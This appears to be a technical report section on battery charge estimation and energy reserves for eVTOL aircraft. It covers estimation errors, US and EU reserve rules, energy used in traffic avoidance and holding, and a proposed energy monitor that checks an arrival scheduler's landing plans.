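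A Kalman filter limits drift in the estimated charge by using the estimate to predict the voltage, then adjusting it when the measured voltage differs. The filter needs accurate values for each cell's resistance and other properties. If it underestimates the resistance by 0.010 ohms, a cruise current of 3.7 amperes makes the measured voltage 37 millivolts lower than predicted. With a resting voltage that falls by about 8 millivolts per percentage point of charge, this would appear as nearly five points of missing charge. That error is on the safe side, but overestimating the resistance would make the battery appear to hold more charge than it does.

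Neural networks can learn the relationship from recorded flights. In *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System with a Silicon-Validated Spiking State-of-Charge Core*, Dikmen (2026) tested several networks on a public dataset of 22 cells that a laboratory had put through repeated eVTOL flights. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points of charge. The first column shows errors on one fixed set of five cells not used in training. For the second, Dikmen retrained each network five times so that every cell served once as a test cell.

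| Network | Five fixed test cells | All cells in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Dikmen's low-power spiking network | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The choice of test cells affected measured accuracy more than the choice of network did. Reporting only the first column would make the best two estimators look considerably more accurate than they are on other cells.

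Even an error of 2.6 points is too large for the arrival scheduler's design domain, which assumed charge reports within 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 13 per cent of reports would be more than 3 points too high. The scheduler would have to allow for errors of 8.2 points to reduce that share to one report in 1,000. The true distribution may have more large errors than a bell curve. An aircraft's battery also contains thousands of cells, and the weakest may reach its voltage limit well before the average cell does.

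Errors in predicted flight time depend on how the aircraft uses the charge. At the notional cruise current, 2.6 points of charge equal about a minute of flight, and the 8.2-point allowance equals more than three minutes. Few studies predict flight time directly. Dikmen cites one by Uhm and Kim, which combined a Kalman filter with a prediction of remaining flying time, but for a small drone. A certifier would need to know the errors in minutes for the actual aircraft, and especially how often the predicted time was too long.

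### Predicting the power for a landing

Tu and colleagues predict whether the battery can still deliver enough power. Their method finds the largest current the battery can sustain for a chosen period, from 10 seconds to 10 minutes, and still supply an emergency landing that draws a discharge rate of 5 C for 105 seconds. Each cell must stay above 3 volts and below 50°C throughout.

The software starts with a trial current. One model predicts how long the battery could supply it before reaching a limit. If that is long enough, a second model calculates the battery's state at the end of the period, and the first model checks whether a landing is possible from there. The software then tries a higher current if the landing is possible and a lower one if not, halving the range of currents to search each time.

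In simulation, the available power fell as the flight went on and as the chosen period grew longer. Leaving out the landing or the temperature limit made the battery look more capable than it was. The researchers used one type of cell and kept the surrounding air at 25°C, so the results do not cover cold weather.

The method uses neural networks to correct a simple physical model of the battery and to predict how long the charge will last. A monitor built this way would therefore contain learned components that need their own assurance. The network that predicts the remaining time has only about seven numerical inputs, which suits it to formal verification. But a proof could show only that the network agrees with the battery model within some margin, so engineers would still have to test the model against real, ageing batteries.

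A monitor can estimate a cell's resistance during each take-off. If the current rises by 12.5 amperes and the cell voltage immediately drops by half a volt, the resistance is 0.040 ohms, and conventional software can calculate that the voltage would fall below the 3-volt limit in a landing at 20 per cent charge. The monitor could do this before the aircraft left the area of the departure vertiport. It would need to add a margin, because resistance usually rises as a cell empties.

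### Reserves in minutes and reserves by performance

The United States sets the reserve in minutes. The FAA first proposed to treat powered-lift aircraft like aeroplanes, which must carry a reserve of 30 minutes by day and 45 at night. According to Aerospace America, industry groups objected that these reserves were excessive for short urban trips by aircraft that could land on almost any flat, open surface. AIN (2024) reported that the final rule allows the 20-minute helicopter reserve only if the aircraft can land vertically at any point along the route. Otherwise the aeroplane reserve applies.

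These figures are for flights under visual rules. Under instrument rules, the reserve is 30 minutes for aircraft that qualify for the helicopter provisions and 45 for the rest, according to the current eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The FAA may approve a different visual-rules reserve for a specific route with suitable landing areas, but must also state it in minutes. The aircraft's performance therefore determines which number applies, but not how much energy it needs to land.

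At the notional cruise current, a 20-minute reserve takes 49 per cent of the battery's capacity. The flight uses another 62 per cent, so an aircraft with that battery could not legally make the trip in the United States without cutting the cruise from 15 minutes to about 10.

European Union rules for VTOL-capable aircraft, published on EUR-Lex, set the final energy reserve by performance. The aircraft must have enough energy to abandon a landing at the decision point, fly around and return to that point. The operator must assume unfavourable conditions and high consumption, use the performance that remains after a critical failure, and account for battery degradation. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex IX (Part-IAM)* (2025) adds a minimum of five minutes' flying time and sets contingency energy at 10 per cent of the energy planned for the trip.

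Five minutes at the cruise current uses 12 per cent of the battery, but at the landing current it would use 42 per cent. The European approach therefore gives a monitor a better target, because it starts from a manoeuvre whose energy engineers can calculate. EASA also warns that an aircraft may have plenty of energy after a failure and still be unable to reach a landing site, for example because a component has overheated.

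The European rules give the pilot a job much like an energy monitor's. The pilot compares the usable energy with a conservative estimate of what the rest of the flight needs. If the usable energy will not cover both that estimate and the final reserve, the pilot diverts or replans. Once committed to a landing site, the pilot declares "minimum fuel" if a further delay could use part of the final reserve. If the aircraft will land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe site, the pilot declares an emergency.

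### Energy spent avoiding traffic

An energy prediction also has to allow for unplanned manoeuvres. In *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026), Zongo and Wei, who also tested the position-error filters, measured the extra energy these manoeuvres use. They simulated 71,767 flight segments through a circular sector with a radius of 10 nautical miles (19 km), using aircraft resembling Joby's six-rotor design. A conventional algorithm, Modified Voltage Potential, checked for conflicts up to 90 seconds ahead and made the smallest velocity change needed to keep aircraft at least 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km) apart.

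| Aircraft in the sector | Median extra energy | 95th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98% | 4.51% | 6.98% |
| 20 | 0.94% | 3.84% | 12.56% |
| 40 | 1.13% | 4.38% | 22.97% |
| 60 | 1.44% | 5.30% | 44.23% |

More traffic hardly changed the energy used by a typical flight but greatly increased it for the worst ones, because a few aircraft had to avoid several others for a long time. Zongo and Wei suggest a margin of 4 to 5 per cent, which covers about 95 per cent of flights. At 18 landings an hour, about nine of the aircraft reaching the two-pad vertiport in a ten-hour day would still have exceeded that margin. The European contingency of 10 per cent would cover most of those, but not the worst cases. For the notional flight, using 44 per cent more energy in cruise would take an extra 16 per cent of the battery, which is more than the landing uses.

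The study covers only cruise at a single altitude, and nobody has validated its power model against flight tests. Zongo and Wei point out that an error in the model largely cancels out, because they compare two results from the same model. They expect higher energy use near vertiports, where aircraft change between wing-borne and vertical flight. A learned separation policy might use more or less energy than the conventional algorithm.

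The measure of extra energy may leave out some of the energy used on detours. It divides the energy used by the length of the path and compares the result with that of an undisturbed flight at the most efficient speed. If that length is the distance actually flown, a detour that makes the trip 10 per cent longer adds nothing to the figure as long as the aircraft keeps to its efficient speed. A monitor would also have to count the extra distance. The runs launched 77,000 aircraft, about 5,200 more than appear in the results. If the missing aircraft had long conflicts, the upper percentiles are too low.

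### Prediction intervals and their coverage

Zongo and Wei also trained a neural network to predict the extra energy at the start of cruise, from the aircraft's position, the surrounding traffic and the conflicts the algorithm had already detected. Later encounters are unpredictable, so the network gives a range as well as a single figure. It predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of log(1 + δ), where δ is the extra energy as a fraction. A 90 per cent interval for δ then runs from

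exp(μ − 1.645σ) − 1 to exp(μ + 1.645σ) − 1.

If μ is 0.015 and σ is 0.02, the upper end is 4.9 per cent. The lower end is −1.8 per cent, which is impossible because the undisturbed flight is the most efficient.

Coverage, the share of actual results that fall inside the intervals, was 96 per cent for the 80 per cent intervals and 98 per cent for the 90 per cent intervals. The intervals were too wide because the network's uncertainty estimates were about 50 per cent too high. Zongo and Wei consider this desirable for safety, and an operator who carried the upper end of the 90 per cent interval as a margin would run short less often than the stated 90 per cent implies.

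Coverage of 98 per cent is an average over easy and difficult flights. If four-fifths of flights meet little traffic and always stay inside their intervals, then one in ten of the remaining flights falls outside its interval. Almost every miss will be a flight that needs more extra energy than its interval allows for, since the extra energy cannot be negative. The researchers measured coverage on the same data they had used to choose the final version of the network, so coverage might be lower on new flights.

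### Six aircraft and one pad

Waiting for a pad can use far more energy than avoiding traffic. When one pad closes at the two-pad vertiport, the last of the six inbound aircraft waits seven and a half minutes. The aircraft from the energy study provides an example of how much energy hovering for that long would use.

Momentum theory treats the rotors as a disc that pushes air downwards. If the air passes through the disc at speed *v*, it eventually reaches twice that speed below. The mass of air moved each second is ρ*Av*, where ρ is the density of air and *A* the total disc area, so the thrust is

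*T* = ρ*Av* × 2*v*, which gives *v* = √(*T* ÷ 2ρ*A*).

In a hover, thrust equals weight. The aircraft has a mass of 2,177 kg, so *T* is 21,360 newtons. Six rotors with a diameter of 2.9 metres have a total area of 39.6 square metres, and air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kg per cubic metre. The air therefore passes through the rotors at 14.8 metres a second, and the power is

*P* = *Tv* ≈ 317 kilowatts.

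That is the theoretical minimum. Adding the study's cruise allowances for uneven airflow, motor losses and onboard equipment raises it to about 430 kilowatts, which still excludes rotor blade drag. The table gives the share of the 136 kWh battery that each way of waiting would use. The first column uses the rate assumed for circling aircraft in the scheduler's design domain, one percentage point a minute.

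| Place in the queue | Wait (minutes) | Slow circling | Cruise at 1.48 C | Hover, theoretical minimum | Hover with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| 4th | 4.5 | 4.5% | 11.1% | 17.5% | 23.7% |
| 6th | 7.5 | 7.5% | 18.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |

The last aircraft would use nearly 40 kWh even at the theoretical minimum. How an aircraft waits matters as much as how long it waits. In the scheduler's design domain, four aircraft with 25 per cent charge could take turns on one pad if they circled slowly, but if they hovered, only the first would land with more than 20 per cent. That calculation left out the energy for landing, which an operator would have to add for every aircraft.

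Schedulers have accounted for battery limits for some time. In *eVTOL Arrival Sequencing and Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility*, Kleinbekman, Mitici and Wei calculated the charge needed for each possible arrival time and used it to find the latest time each aircraft could land. They used these times as limits in a mixed-integer program with 90 seconds between landings. In their example, an aircraft with 14 per cent charge went ahead of one with 25 per cent, which had to wait about three minutes. The program scheduled 40 aircraft in 79 seconds. However, the researchers had to assume the battery's characteristics, and the program treated each aircraft's charge as exact.

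### An energy monitor for the scheduler

Learned schedulers may have been trained on a much simpler battery model. For example, the fleet scheduler of Paul and colleagues subtracts a fixed amount of charge for each route from a 110 kWh battery, with no term for voltage or age. A policy trained that way cannot learn that an old battery may fail during landing, so a separate monitor would have to check its plans.

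Each aircraft should send the monitor its estimated charge, the possible error in that estimate, its battery's present capacity, and the lowest charge at which it could still land vertically. The aircraft can calculate this minimum charge better than the ground computer can, because it has the temperature and voltage of each group of cells. The monitor also needs the planned landing times, the wind, the state of both pads, and the free places at neighbouring vertiports.

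**Prediction.** The aircraft in place *k* needs a charge of at least

*c*ₖ = *R* + ε + 1.1[*L* + *W*(*k* − 1)],

where *R* is the reserve, ε the allowance for error in the charge estimate, *L* the charge used by the landing, and *W* the charge used while waiting for one more aircraft to land. The factor 1.1 adds the European contingency of 10 per cent. With a five-minute reserve and the notional flight's currents, *R* is 12.3 points, *L* is 14.6 and *W* is 3.7. With ε at 8.2, the first aircraft needs 36.5 per cent and each later one needs another 4.1 points. If an aircraft cannot land vertically with as little charge as *R*, its own minimum replaces *R*.

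The monitor should act as soon as the plan gives any aircraft a place for which it has too little charge. Suppose all six aircraft took off fully charged and have just finished the notional cruise with 52.6 per cent left. The fourth place requires 48.7 per cent, the fifth 52.8 and the sixth 56.9, so only four aircraft can stay. If the charge estimates were reliable to within 3 points, all six could stay. Better battery estimation would let the vertiport accept more aircraft without changing its pads.

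Like the handover rule for a separation monitor, the battery monitor has to trigger while a safe action is still possible. If another vertiport is four minutes away, an aircraft needs 47.4 per cent charge to divert there. The fifth and sixth aircraft have about five percentage points to spare, which they would use up in just over two minutes of circling at the cruise current. If the monitor delays the trigger in case the pad reopens, an aircraft could end up unable to land at either vertiport.

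**Action.** The monitor should choose the least disruptive action that leaves every aircraft with enough charge.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| A pad closes | Hold aircraft that have not yet left for this vertiport |
| An aircraft has too little charge for its place, but a different order would work | Give it an earlier landing |
| No order works for everyone | Divert an aircraft that can still reach a reserved place elsewhere |
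| An aircraft would land below its reserve even at the nearest safe site | Treat it as an emergency and clear the pad for it |

Holding departures only delays them, because a parked aircraft uses almost no energy. The monitor should also hold take-offs from the vertiport itself, since each one occupies the remaining pad. But if all six stands are full, it has to let an aircraft leave before another can land.

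The monitor will sometimes divert passengers from a pad that reopens a minute later. It could also fail to act if the error in the reported charge exceeds the margin the aircraft reports. The reserve would cover part of such an error, unless the scheduler had already planned to use it. To catch larger errors, the aircraft can estimate charge in two ways, by adding up current over time and from voltage, and report the lower estimate. The two estimates are only partly independent, because a faulty current sensor affects both.

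### When energy and separation limits conflict

Keeping aircraft separated can use up the energy one of them needs to land, and saving energy can bring them too close together. In Kleinbekman and colleagues' example, changing the landing order satisfied both the separation and energy limits. If no landing order satisfies both, conventional software should follow priorities that the operator and the regulator have agreed in advance, not the penalty weights in a learned scheduler's reward.

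If an aircraft is short of energy, the first step should be to delay or divert others that have more charge, so that it lands sooner with the full 90-second gap. The next step should be to use the aircraft's own reserve. If it is on final approach 80 seconds behind another aircraft, it should go around, because the European reserve exists to allow one go-around. This applies even though landing at once would save at least 12 points of charge.

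When the aircraft returns, it can land but cannot safely go around again. The scheduler should have cleared the pad by then. If the gap is still only 80 seconds, the aircraft should land, because a somewhat higher risk on the pad is better than the battery failing in the air. The pilot has the final say, and the 90-second rule should include an explicit exception for this emergency.

Collision avoidance should take priority over energy whenever a collision is seconds away. A 30-second detour uses only about 1.2 points of charge at the cruise current. But an aircraft that obeys a dozen detour commands could lose more than its whole reserve, even though each command was right when the separation policy issued it.

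Rules of the air could reduce that risk by requiring the aircraft with more spare energy to give way. Modified Voltage Potential makes both aircraft move, so designers would have to change it, and aircraft would have to broadcast their energy margins to one another. Operators would then have a reason to understate their charge to gain priority. Regulators could check for this afterwards, since EASA expects operators to keep in-flight energy data for five years.
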